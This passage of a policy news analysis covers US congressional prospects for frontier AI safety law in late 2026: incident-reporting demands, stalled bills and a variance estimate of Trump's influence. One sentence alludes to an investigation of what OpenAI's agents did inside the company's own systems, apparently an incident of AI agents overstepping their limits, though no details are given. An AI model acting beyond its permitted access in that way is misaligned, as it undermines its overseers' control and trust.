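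Hearings don't need a signature. House Democrats who will lead committees have already asked five developers to report serious incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they can demand documents and testimony, including a full account of what OpenAI's agents did inside its own systems. One obstacle within Congress is that any committee chair has an incentive to protect their committee's jurisdiction, whatever they think of the danger. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming chairs lobbied against a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

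By early December, Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier safety. Lieu wanted a vote on his shutdown bill before the session ended, but it was still in committee. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws, and Obernolte, her Republican partner, hadn't agreed to the changes. Hashim nevertheless expects a bill stronger than theirs to pass in early 2027, and thinks that Trump, who hates losing, might sign it. Newton is more cautious. He recalls that Congress argued about social media for years after 2016 and never passed meaningful regulation.

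Suppose that in the summer of 2026 Democrats had an even chance of winning both houses. Suppose also that a binding federal law on frontier safety was 30% likely by the end of 2027 if they did and 15% likely if they didn't. The midterm result then explains only about 3% of the variance in whether such a law exists. Trump's attitude matters much more. If there is a 30% chance that he will accept a bill, and the bill has a 75% chance of becoming law if he does and a 10% chance if he doesn't, his decision explains about 43% of the variance. Wiblin thinks it would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face to change the president's mind, or to persuade enough Republicans to overrule him.
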